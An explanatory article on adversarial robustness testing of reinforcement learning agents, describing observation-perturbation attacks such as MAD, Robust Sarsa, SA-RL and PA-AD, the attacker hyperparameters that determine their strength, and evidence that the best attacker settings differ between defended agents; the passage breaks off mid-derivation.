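# Attacker hyperparameters and broad attack suites in testing the robustness of reinforcement learning agents

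## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to be robust?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. An agent is robust if it keeps collecting reward when conditions worsen, for instance when its sensors give slightly wrong readings. Researchers usually test this by building programs, called attackers, that falsify the agent's readings to do as much harm as possible within a fixed limit, and then measuring how much reward the agent still collects. The strongest attackers are themselves trained by machine learning, and their strength depends on settings such as learning rates. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that produce the strongest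 attackers against one agent often fail against another, so a test with few attackers can make an agent look more robust than it is.

### Policies, returns and simulated robots

At each step the agent observes the state $s$ of its environment and picks an action $a$. The rule by which it picks is its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The environment then pays out a reward $R$ and moves to a new state. The goal, in the survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, is a policy with the highest expected total of rewards over time. That total is the return:

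$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights. An agent under test is a trained policy with fixed weights.

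Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, runs the current policy for a while, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than the policy's average in that state, and then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. That proportion is a hyperparameter, a value that a person fixes before training starts. Other hyperparameters include the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards randomness in the policy's actions so that it keeps exploring.

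The random seed starts the random number generator used to draw the initial weights, the starting positions and the sampled actions. Two training runs with the same hyperparameters but different seeds can produce quite different agents. For this reason, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained 21 agents for every setup in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* and reported the one with median robustness.

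Much of the testing uses simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Gym's *Half Cheetah* page describes HalfCheetah as a two-dimensional robot with nine links. The agent applies torques to six joints and earns reward for moving the robot to the right. It observes 17 numbers, which are the positions and velocities of the body's parts. An episode ends after 1000 steps, according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page. Hopper has one leg and 11 observed numbers, and Walker2d has two legs and 17 observed numbers. The scores that papers report for these tasks are the undiscounted total reward per episode.

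### What the attacker may do

"Robust" has two meanings in this literature. An agent can be robust to changes in the environment, such as a heavier body or a more slippery floor, or to errors in what it observes while the environment stays the same. Work on learned attackers of the kind that Andam and colleagues study concerns errors in observation. Its usual formal setting comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS. A wrong reading doesn't change the car's position, but it may cause the car to steer into a wall.

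Formally, an attacker is a function $\nu$ that takes the true state $s$ and returns a false one, $\nu(s)$. The agent picks its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, and the environment moves on from the true $s$. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, so the false state has to lie in a small set around the true one:

$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s) = \{x : \|x - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest difference in any single component. The attacker may therefore shift all 17 of HalfCheetah's readings at once, each by up to $\epsilon$. This limit is called the attack budget, and it is the same at every step, however much the attacker has used before. In the MuJoCo tasks, Zhang and colleagues apply it to normalised states, in which each reading is rescaled by its usual spread, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.15 is roughly 15 percent of a standard deviation.

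The 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues used the following budgets, which Andam and colleagues kept:

| Task | Observed numbers | Budget $\epsilon$ | Return of an ordinary PPO agent without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7117 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3167 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4472 |

An attacker can make up to a thousand shifts of this size in an episode, so they can cause harm together even if each one looks harmless alone. A good attacker also plans ahead. It can let the agent earn a high reward now if that brings the robot into a posture from which it will fall.

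### Worst-case return, and why tests flatter

The quantity that a robustness test is after is the agent's return under the best possible attacker within the budget. Write $\pi \circ \nu$ for the policy $\pi$ acting on the observations that $\nu$ falsifies. The worst-case return is then

$$J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi) = \min_{\nu:\ \nu(s) \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)} J(\pi \circ \nu)$$

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write out the same quantity with the minimising attacker $\nu^*$ put in:

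$$J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right], \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot|\nu^*(s_t))$$

The reward here may also depend on the next state. The only other difference from the ordinary return is the observation on which the agent acts.

Nobody can try every $\nu$. A tester builds some finite number of attackers, $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_n$, and reports the lowest return that any of them achieves. Since these attackers are a subset of all permitted ones, their minimum cannot lie below the minimum over the whole set:

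$$\min_{i=1,\dots,n} J(\pi \circ \nu_i) \ \ge\ J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi)$$

Adding an attacker can only lower the reported robustness figure or leave it unchanged, so any error from a weak search for attacks makes the agent look more robust than it is. A high figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent is robust or the attackers were poor.

The inequality is guaranteed only for exact expected returns. Testers estimate these returns by averaging over a limited number of episodes (50 per attacker in the 2021 experiments, 1000 in those of Andam and colleagues), and the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be somewhat too low. Running more episodes reduces this error, but not the error from leaving a strong attacker untested.

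A weak attack can make an agent look much more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues attacked one HalfCheetah agent in several ways at the same budget of 0.15. The agent scored 7117 without attack and 5486 under random noise, so a tester who tried only noise would have concluded that it loses less than a quarter of its return. An attack that searches for the observation that changes the agent's action most reduced the score to 1836. Robust Sarsa, which first trains a network to estimate how good the agent's actions are, reduced it to 489. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning reduced it to −660, which means that the robot ran backwards. The worst-case return may be even lower, because a neural network only approximates the best attacker. For this reason, the 2021 paper puts the name of this last attack, "optimal", in quotation marks.

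Another HalfCheetah agent in the same experiments, trained with a defence, scored only 3632 without attack but kept 3028 under the strongest attacker found. Choosing by ordinary return would favour the undefended agent, which does far worse under attack. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues shows the same thing in a toy environment with three states. The best ordinary policy earns no reward once an attacker mixes up the states it observes, while a policy that acts at random still earns some because it ignores its observations.

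Weak attacks distort comparisons between agents more than they distort single scores. Suppose agent A has a worst-case return of 1000 and agent B has one of 500. If the tester's attackers happen to work well against A but poorly against B, the tester may measure 1100 for A and 2000 for B. B would then wrongly rank as more robust, even though both figures are valid upper bounds on the agents' worst-case returns.

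### A case where the best attacker is known

In a small enough world, one can compute the worst-case return instead of estimating it. Zhang and colleagues use a grid on which the agent walks from a start cell to a target. Reaching the target gives a reward of +1 and ends the game, and each encounter with a trap gives a reward of −1. The attacker can report to the agent a neighbouring cell (up, down, left or right) in place of its true one. The agent's policy is a table with one entry per cell, so the attacker has no neural network to exploit. Without an attacker, the agent reaches the target and earns +1.

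To find the best attacker, one treats the agent as part of the environment. The agent's table is fixed, so from the attacker's side there is only a world that responds to false reports, and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. That is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and a finite one. The 2020 paper gives an update rule that solves it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_{\hat{s} \in \mathcal{B}(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

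Here $V(s)$ is the agent's return from cell $s$ under attack, $\mathcal{B}(s)$ is the set of cells that the attacker may report, and $p$ is the probability of landing in $s'$. The procedure starts with any guess for $V$. For each cell, it goes through the false reports, looks up what the agent would do after each, calculates the value of doing that from the true cell, and keeps the lowest value. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating these steps converges to the agent's exact value under the best attacker. A grid of 25 cells with four possible reports in each has up to $4^{25}$ attackers, about $10^{15}$, and the procedure finds the best one without listing them all.

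Under that attacker, the agent on the grid repeatedly runs into a trap and never reaches the target. The 2021 paper gives its reward as minus infinity. This must be the undiscounted total over an endless game, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return can't fall below −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. By either measure, an agent that looked perfect has a worst case about as bad as the game permits.

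Zhang and colleagues then held this attacker fixed and computed a new policy against it that remembers past observations. The new policy collects nearly the full reward. But the attacker was the best one against the old policy, and the new agent's score against it is a test with $n = 1$. By the inequality, this score gives an upper bound on the new agent's worst-case return but no lower bound.

This computation isn't possible in HalfCheetah, because each state consists of 17 continuous numbers and there is no list of cells to go through. The tester instead has to train a network to act as the attacker, which requires choosing hyperparameters.

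### Defence settings and attacker settings

A defence is a training method meant to produce robust agents. Six of them recur in this literature, and Andam and colleagues tested them all:

- SA-Reg, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, penalises the agent during training if a permitted change in the observation could change its actions much.
- Radial trains the agent on a pessimistic version of the PPO loss, computed as if an attacker had made good actions as improbable, and bad actions as probable, as the budget allows.
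- WocaR-RL trains an additional network to estimate how much return each action would leave under attack, and steers the agent towards actions with a high estimate.
- SA-ATLA trains the agent and an attacker in turns, and the attacker learns directly which false state to show.
- PA-ATLA also takes turns, with an attacker that learns which action it wants from the agent and then computes a false state to induce it.
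- Advis, which Andam and colleagues propose, estimates the return under attack by reweighting experience that ordinary training has already collected, and trains the agent on that estimate.

Each defence has hyperparameters. For SA-Reg, the most important is the robustness coefficient, which weights the penalty relative to the ordinary training loss. Attackers have hyperparameters too, and the two sets are easy to confuse because PPO often trains both sides, so they share names. In the study by Andam and colleagues, the search for a good SA-Reg agent covered learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.0004, two entropy coefficients and four robustness coefficients. The search for good PA-AD attackers, one of the kinds used, covered 432 combinations, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, three entropy coefficients, two clip ranges and two types of network unit. An earlier search in *Who Is the Strongest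 Enemy?* (2021) covered 216 attacker configurations on Walker.

In the notation above, defence settings determine $\pi$, so changing them produces a new agent with a new worst-case return. Attacker settings determine which $\nu_i$ enter the test, so changing them may change the reported figure but not the agent or its worst-case return. A good test will detect the weaker agent that results from a poorly tuned defence, but a poorly tuned attacker weakens the test itself and makes the agent look more robust than it is.

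The distinction between defence settings and attack settings is slightly less clear for SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA, which include an attacker in training. That attacker's settings count as defence settings because they shape the agent, and the test then trains new attackers against the finished agent. The choice of test attackers can still depend on the training settings. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues searched only test attackers with learning rates between 0.3 and 3 times those of the training-time attacker or, for agents trained without one, those of the agent itself. This assumes that the strongest attackers have learning rates close to those used in training.

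## How do learned attackers work, and which settings decide their strength?

Some attacks need no training. They are cheap, and their weaknesses explain why researchers began to train attackers.

### Attacks that train nothing

Random noise shifts each reading by a random amount within the budget. Few of the permitted shifts do much harm, so a random draw seldom produces one, and even more rarely several in a row.

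Maximal action difference (MAD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper, searches for the permitted observation that changes the agent's action most. In the MuJoCo tasks the policy is a normal distribution. The network outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$ for each state, and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the actions is the same in every state. The attack solves

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)} (\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s))$$

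This quantity is the change in the mean action, measured relative to how much the agent's actions already vary. The search follows the gradient, the direction in which a small shift of the observation increases the quantity fastest. At the true state the quantity is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and the search needs a random push to start. Andam and colleagues found that the public code for SA-Reg, which solves the same problem during training, shrank this push by mistake, so early in training the search hardly left its starting point. Most later codebases build on that code and inherited the error.

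The critic-gradient attack takes reward into account. A critic is a network that estimates future return. The attack uses a critic $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its own policy afterwards. Starting from the true state $s^0$, the attack repeats the step

$$s^{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s^0)}\left(s^k - \eta \nabla_{s^k} Q(s^0, \pi(s^k))\right)$$

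where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathrm{Proj}$ moves the result back within the budget. The false observation enters only through the action $\pi(s^k)$. The first argument of $Q$ stays at $s^0$ because the robot is still there, whatever it observes. An earlier version of the attack evaluated $Q$ at the false state, and Zhang and colleagues report that the corrected form works better.

The quality of its critic limits how strong this attack can be. PPO doesn't train a suitable critic, because its critic $V(s)$ estimates the value of a state, not of an action. Searching for a false state $\hat{s}$ with a low $V(\hat{s})$ doesn't solve the problem, because $V(\hat{s})$ is the value of being in $\hat{s}$, and the robot isn't in $\hat{s}$. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the critic attack harmed the undefended HalfCheetah agent slightly less than random noise did.

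Even with a perfect critic, the attack would miss some harm that builds up over many steps. $Q$ includes future rewards, but only those the agent would collect if it received true readings from the next step on. Suppose an attacker can make a walking robot either slow down or lean forward. With no further attack, the slow robot would collect another 600 in reward, while the leaning robot would regain its balance and collect another 900. The critic attack therefore makes the robot slow down. But a second false reading would topple the leaning robot and leave it with 50, while the slow robot is stable and would still collect 550 under any further attack. The better attacker therefore makes the robot lean first. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* calls attacks that plan only one step "myopic" and proves that in some environments they miss the strongest attacker. Random noise and MAD are cruder still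 because they ignore reward.

### Robust Sarsa

Robust Sarsa (RS), also from the 2020 paper, uses the same gradient search as the critic attack but trains a new critic for it. It is named after Sarsa, an older algorithm that learns from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action.

The tester first runs the fixed agent without attack and records such sequences, $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i, a'_i)$. A network $Q$ then learns to minimise this loss over batches of $N$ sequences:

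$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{RS}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{B}(a_i)} \left(Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right)^2$$

The first sum compares $Q(s_i, a_i)$ with a second estimate of the same return, which adds the reward the agent actually received to the discounted estimate for what follows. Training brings the two closer, so the estimates for states that led to a late fall gradually come to reflect it.

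The second sum is the robustness term. For each recorded action, it finds the nearby action $\hat{a}$ at which the estimate changes most and penalises that change. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a neighbourhood that extends 0.05 in each direction when actions range from 0 to 1. The network learns only from actions that the agent took, so its estimates for actions in between can dip sharply where the real return does not. A gradient search readily finds these dips and returns an observation that does little harm, so the penalty smooths them out.

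The finished attacker consists of the trained network and the gradient search. At every time step, it starts from the true state, takes a few gradient steps against $Q$, and passes the result to the agent. The gradient depends on how the agent's action changes with the observation, so calculating it requires access to the agent's weights.

RS uses the new critic instead of the one left over from the agent's training, so it depends on the settings the tester chooses for training that critic. RS also keeps some of the critic attack's short-sightedness. The new critic is trained on runs without an attack, so its $Q$ also estimates the return as if the agent will receive true readings after the current step. In the example above, even a perfectly trained RS attacker would make the robot slow down.

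### SA-RL and the lemma behind it

SA-RL, the attack from the 2021 paper, trains a policy that chooses the false state directly. Its justification is a lemma that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020, which states in general terms the idea already used on the grid. Take an agent whose policy $\pi$ is fixed and depends only on the current observation. Now construct a new decision process in which the attacker acts. Its states are the true states $s$ of the environment, and its actions are the states $\hat{s}$ that it can report. The probability of moving to $s'$ is

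$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\, p(s'|s,a)$$

and the attacker's reward for a permitted report $\hat{s} \in \mathcal{B}(s)$ is

$$\hat{R}(s,\hat{s},s') = -\frac{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\, p(s'|s,a)\, R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\, p(s'|s,a)}$$

The reward for a report outside $\mathcal{B}(s)$ is a large negative constant. By the lemma, an optimal policy of this new process is an optimal attacker against $\pi$.

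The fraction is the agent's average reward when the move ends in $s'$, and the minus sign makes that reward a loss for the attacker. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. If a false report makes the agent choose them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the attacker's reward is −0.3.

Maximising the attacker's return therefore minimises the agent's, and the large penalty rules out forbidden reports. An ordinary finite decision process always has an optimal policy that uses no randomness and depends only on the current state. So the strongest attacker needs neither memory nor randomness, and it plans ahead because its return includes later rewards. In the robot example, it would choose the lean.

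The lemma requires an agent without memory. If the agent remembers past observations, its next action depends on more than the current report, and the attacker may need to track the past too. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a network with memory whenever the agent had one.

The algorithm of the 2021 paper puts the lemma into practice as follows:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a distribution over shifts, from which the program draws a shift $\Delta$.
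2. The program adds $\Delta$ to $s$ and clips every component to the budget, which gives $\hat{s}$.
3. The agent acts on $\hat{s}$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and the next true state $s'$.
4. The program stores $(s, \Delta, -r, s')$. After each batch, PPO or a similar algorithm adjusts the attacker's network to make shifts with high returns more likely.

Training the attacker produces a network that outputs a false state in a single pass. The attack requires the ability to run the agent, but not access to its gradients.

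The lemma identifies the optimal attacker but doesn't guarantee that this procedure finds it. Unlike the exact computation on the grid, training in HalfCheetah lets the attacker try only a tiny fraction of all shifts, and only in the states the robot visits. The attacker's network can represent only some of the possible attackers. PPO improves it in small steps, so training may stop at an attacker that no small change improves, even though a very different one would do far more harm. Training also ends after a fixed number of steps, even if the attacker is still improving. Hyperparameters affect all of these limits.

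### PA-AD

A false observation affects the environment only through the agent's action, so *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* treats every attack on observations as a change of the policy from $\pi(\cdot|s)$ to $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$. Its attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), divides the search into two parts. The director, a trained policy, chooses how the agent's behaviour should change. The actor, a solver that needs no training, finds a permitted observation that causes that change.

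The form of the director's output depends on the agent. For an agent that picks at random among finitely many actions, the director outputs a direction $d$ with one number per action. These numbers sum to zero, because probability that one action gains must come from the others. The actor then looks for the observation that moves the action probabilities as far as possible in exactly that direction:

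$$g(d,s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)} \|\pi(\tilde{s}) - \pi(s)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\pi(\tilde{s}) - \pi(s))^\top d = \|\pi(\tilde{s}) - \pi(s)\|\,\|d\|$$

The paper proves that among all the policies an attacker can induce, at least one of the worst for the agent lies on the outer boundary, where no permitted observation would move the policy further in the same direction. The director therefore only has to search over directions, because always pushing the policy as far as possible still allows the strongest attack.

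In MuJoCo the director names a target action $\hat{a}$, for instance six joint torques in HalfCheetah, and the actor looks for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to it:

$$\tilde{s} = \arg\min_{\bar{s} \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)} \|\pi(\bar{s}) - \hat{a}\|^2$$

The agent then acts on $\tilde{s}$, the director receives the negative of the agent's reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the director. The training loop is the same as in SA-RL, except that the learned policy chooses six numbers for HalfCheetah instead of 17. The reduction is greater for Ant, a four-legged robot whose observations contain 111 numbers.

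The paper proves that, in finite decision processes, an optimal director with an exact actor yields an optimal attacker. The idea carries over to deterministic agents with continuous actions, because the director can target any action that a permitted observation can induce. In practice, both the director and the actor are approximations. The director is a neural network, with the same problems as the attacker in SA-RL, and Andam and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for the actor. FGSM calculates the gradient once and shifts every reading by the full budget in the direction that reduces the distance to the target. If the agent's network is strongly nonlinear within the budget, one step can miss an observation that several smaller steps would have found.

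The main text of the 2026 paper gives the formula above, but its appendix gives an objective that maximises $\|\pi(\tilde{s}) - \pi(s)\|$ and omits the target action. This is probably a misprint. If the code used the appendix's objective, the director's output would have no effect and PA-AD would amount to an attack like MAD.

### What the settings do

Andam and colleagues tried every combination of the following values:

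| Attack | Setting | Values |
|---|---|---|
| RS | Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 |
| | Weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{RS}}$ of the robustness term | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| | Polyak rate | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 |
| SA-RL | Learning rate of the policy | 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 |
| | Learning rate of the critic | the same five |
| | Entropy coefficient | 0, 0.00001 |
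| | Squashing | yes, no |
| | Initial log standard deviation | −1, −2 |
| PA-AD | Learning rate of the policy | 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 |
| | Learning rate of the critic | the same six |
| | Type of network unit | ReLU, tanh |
| | Entropy coefficient | 0, 0.0001, 0.001 |
| | Clip range | 0.2, 0.3 |

This makes 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 configurations for RS, 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 200 for SA-RL and 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 432 for PA-AD. With three seeds for each of the 776 configurations, every agent faces 2328 attackers. The paper calls the policy's learning rate by its usual name, "actor learning rate". In PA-AD, this is the learning rate of the director's network, because the part called the actor doesn't learn.

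A badly chosen hyperparameter can make an attacker harmless in several ways. In RS, a learning rate that is too low leaves the critic close to its random initial weights after training. Its gradient is then nearly unrelated to the agent's return, so the attack is hardly better than noise. If the rate is too high, each update overshoots, and the critic's estimates may swing wildly or grow without limit.

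The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{RS}}$ is a setting of the attacker, separate from the robustness coefficient of a defence. If it is zero, nothing smooths out the false dips in the critic. If it is too high, training can satisfy the penalty by giving all actions in a state nearly the same value. The gradient then almost vanishes, and the search may stay close to the true state. The agent would then keep nearly its full return because the attack was so weak.

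The Polyak rate sets how quickly a copy of the critic follows the critic itself. The loss compares the critic's estimate with a target that also contains an estimate, and training can become unstable if both change at once. A common remedy is to calculate the target with the copy, which moves a small fraction of the way towards the current critic after each update. At a rate of 0.05 the copy largely catches up within some tens of updates, while at 0.001 it takes thousands. The instability returns if the rate is too high, but if it is too low, training may end before the critic's estimates for the states that caused a fall reflect it.

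SA-RL and PA-AD each train two networks, a policy and a critic, which PPO uses to estimate whether a step turned out better than expected. With too low a learning rate, the policy in SA-RL stays near its starting point, where its shifts are random, so the attack is practically the random noise attack. With too high a rate, the policy may settle on a single crude shift after a few batches and stop exploring. The critic has to predict from a posture that the agent will fall, perhaps fifty steps in advance, so that PPO credits the shift that caused the posture. If the critic learns too slowly to keep up with the changing policy, PPO credits shifts that had no part in the fall. Because the two learning rates depend on each other, it makes sense to test them in pairs.

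The entropy coefficient matters because the first harmful strategy an attacker finds is often not the best. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues shows HalfCheetah and Ant agents that stop moving under RS but run backwards under SA-RL, which loses them far more reward. If the coefficient is too low, the attacker may explore too little and get stuck at making the agent stop. A coefficient that is too high rewards random shifts for their own sake, so the attacker remains noisy.

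Squashing is one of two ways to keep SA-RL within the budget $\epsilon$. With squashing, the last layer of the network limits each output to between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies it by $\epsilon$. Without it, the network may output any number, and the program clips it to the budget. An output of twice the budget then has the same effect as one of ten times the budget, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust them.

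The initial standard deviation determines how widely the first shifts vary. A log standard deviation of −1 corresponds to 0.37 and −2 to 0.14. If the shifts initially centre on zero and the program clips the raw output, as in the 2021 algorithm, it clips about 68 percent of them to HalfCheetah's budget of 0.15 with the larger standard deviation and about 27 percent with the smaller. In Walker2d, where the budget is 0.05, the figures are about 89 and 71 percent. An attacker whose first shifts are mostly clipped learns little about the effect of shifts smaller than the budget.

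The remaining settings of PA-AD are less likely to ruin an attacker on their own and matter mostly in combination with the learning rates. A wider clip range makes learning faster but less stable. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs, and tanh units level off for large positive or negative ones. Either kind of unit may therefore stop responding to its input, and large updates make this more likely.

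Each setting has a sensible middle range, but that range depends on the agent, because the agent is part of the attacker's training environment. For example, a defence may make the agent respond less to small changes, which gives the attacker a weaker signal from each trial. This may help explain why the strongest configurations mostly differ between agents.

Even a large grid leaves out some settings. Zhang and colleagues varied whether the learning rate shrinks during training, but the 2026 grids include neither this setting nor the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, harm 500 steps later counts for less than 1 percent of its size. Training therefore gives the attacker little reward for setting up a late fall, although the episode score counts the resulting loss in full.

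### Access and cost

The attacks differ in what the tester has to know about the agent and in how long each attacker trains. The training lengths below are those of Andam and colleagues:

| Attack | Needs the agent's weights? | Training steps per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | None |
| MAD | Yes | None |
| Critic gradient | Yes, and a critic | None |
| RS | Yes | 200,000 if $\lambda_{\mathrm{RS}} = 0$, otherwise 1 million |
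| SA-RL | No | 2 million |
| PA-AD | Yes | 2 million |

Developers who test their own agent have its weights, so for them only the amount of computation matters. SA-RL is useful to an outsider because it treats the agent as a black box. But keeping the weights secret is weak protection against the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues also tried an existing attack called Snooping, which trains an imitator on 100 episodes of the agent's behaviour, runs MAD on the imitator and shows the resulting observations to the real agent. On the undefended HalfCheetah agent, Snooping did slightly more harm than MAD with full access.

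In the RS grid, 24 configurations have $\lambda_{\mathrm{RS}} = 0$ and 120 don't, so one seed of the whole grid takes about 125 million training steps. SA-RL takes 400 million and PA-AD 864 million. With three seeds, the suite needs about 4.2 billion steps to test a single agent, roughly 2000 times the 2 million steps used to train that agent.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports that PA-AD converges faster than SA-RL, takes less running time and is less sensitive to hyperparameters. This is plausible, since PA-AD's policy has fewer numbers to choose and doesn't have to learn how to induce an action, which the solver handles. But the comparison comes from the researchers who designed PA-AD, and the attack may still be sensitive to its hyperparameters. SA-RL was also the stronger attack on the undefended HalfCheetah agent.

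### When the observation is an image

The difference between choosing a shift and choosing an action is much larger when the agent observes images. For Atari games, SA-RL has to output a change for every pixel, while PA-AD chooses among at most 18 actions. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* found that SA-RL hardly affected the agents when both attackers had the same number of training steps. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, one agent scored 20 under SA-RL and −21 under PA-AD.

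Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, studied robots that see camera images and choose continuous actions. An image of 84 by 84 pixels with three colour channels has 21,168 numbers. An attacker's policy that must output a change for each of them learns by trying random changes and observing the reward, which is a single number per step and gives little information about which changes helped. Learning therefore needs far more trials than it would with fewer outputs, and the estimated direction of improvement is very noisy.

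Their own attack, SEBA, trains a network to generate the changes, using a critic rather than random trials to improve it. The critic is trained first, on the agent's behaviour under attack, and its gradient then shows whether each pixel should become brighter or darker. This resembles RS, except that SEBA's critic learns from attacked runs and so accounts for the agent seeing further false images. Training the critic on clean images instead weakened the attack on all five tasks. SEBA also learns a model of the environment and draws part of its experience from it, which cut the real environment steps from 800,000 to 160,000 at about the same strength. SA-RL and PA-AD used 4 million.

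These are the average returns on two of the tasks:

| Attack | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 859 | 944 |
| SA-RL | 272 | 631 |
| PA-AD | 147 | 324 |
| MAD | 29 | 150 |
| SEBA | 2 | 36 |

MAD, which needs no training and ignores reward, did more harm than SA-RL and PA-AD on all five tasks. A learned attacker can plan ahead, but this helps only if its training succeeds, and one that trains badly can be weaker than a simple search. A tester who used only SA-RL on these agents would have greatly overestimated their robustness.

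The result is weaker evidence about PA-AD than about SA-RL. Huang and colleagues adapted both attacks by giving them SEBA's image generator, and they describe both as policies that output the change to the image. In the original PA-AD, the learned policy chooses an action, and its range of choices doesn't grow with the number of pixels. PA-AD was stronger than SEBA on three Atari games in the same study. Huang and colleagues also ran the competing attacks with the best reported configurations, which other researchers had found on other agents. Some of the weakness of SA-RL and PA-AD may therefore come from these borrowed settings rather than from the images.

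## Do the attacker settings that work best against one agent work against another?

Settings that work best against one agent mostly don't work against another, judging by a test that Andam and colleagues ran with PA-AD, the attack that learns which action to induce. The result is plausible, because reinforcement learning usually needs different settings for different tasks. But the test doesn't separate real differences between agents from luck in training the attackers, and it doesn't measure how far a tester would misjudge an agent's return by reusing settings tuned against another agent.

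### The overlap test

Andam and colleagues trained six defences, presumably the same six as in their main comparison, and attacked each with all 432 PA-AD configurations in their grid. They counted one attacker per configuration. For each defence, they kept the 5 percent of configurations that left the lowest returns. They then compared these sets in pairs by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of configurations in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

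$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Five percent of 432 is 21.6, so each set has about 22 members. If two sets share $k$ members, then 44 − $k$ different configurations appear in at least one of them, and the similarity is $k/(44-k)$:

| Shared configurations | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.52 |
| 22 | 1 |

The measure is strict. Two sets that share half their members score only a third.

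Two sets of 22 settings drawn at random from 432 share about 1.1 settings on average (22 × 22 / 432), which gives a similarity near 0.03. They share none in about 31 percent of cases and four or more, a similarity of at least 0.10, in about 2 percent. A similarity of 0.10 between two particular defences would therefore be some evidence that settings carry over. But six defences make 15 pairs, and chance alone would produce at least one similarity that high about a quarter of the time.

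Andam and colleagues describe the similarity as low and conclude that the best configurations don't transfer across defences. They give the values only in a figure, and don't name the environment in the text or the caption. Without the values, "low" could mean no better than chance or it could mean 0.3. The best configuration against one agent has about a 5 percent probability of being among the best 22 against another if the similarity is at chance level, but close to a 50 percent probability if it is 0.3.

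The test also covers only one attack family. Robust Sarsa trains a critic but no policy, so its settings might transfer better or worse than PA-AD's. There seems to be no independent replication yet. Andam and colleagues' companion paper from the same month also tests agents against a large population of attackers, but it has the same three authors.

### Why a new agent is a new learning problem

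The lemma behind SA-RL treats the agent as part of the attacker's environment, which is a reason to expect attacker settings to transfer poorly. Replacing the agent changes what happens after a false observation and how much reward the attacker gets from it, even though the robot, the reward function and the attack budget stay the same. The same is true of PA-AD, because the action its solver can induce depends on how the agent responds to false observations. Choosing attacker settings for a new agent is therefore like choosing the settings of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for a new task.

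To see how this could change the best learning rate, suppose that an agent's return varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 500. The attacker discovers a new strategy that lowers the return of an undefended agent by 1000 on average, but that of a defended agent by only 100. To tell that the new strategy is better, at a difference of two standard errors, the attacker needs about

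$$n = 8\left(\frac{500}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

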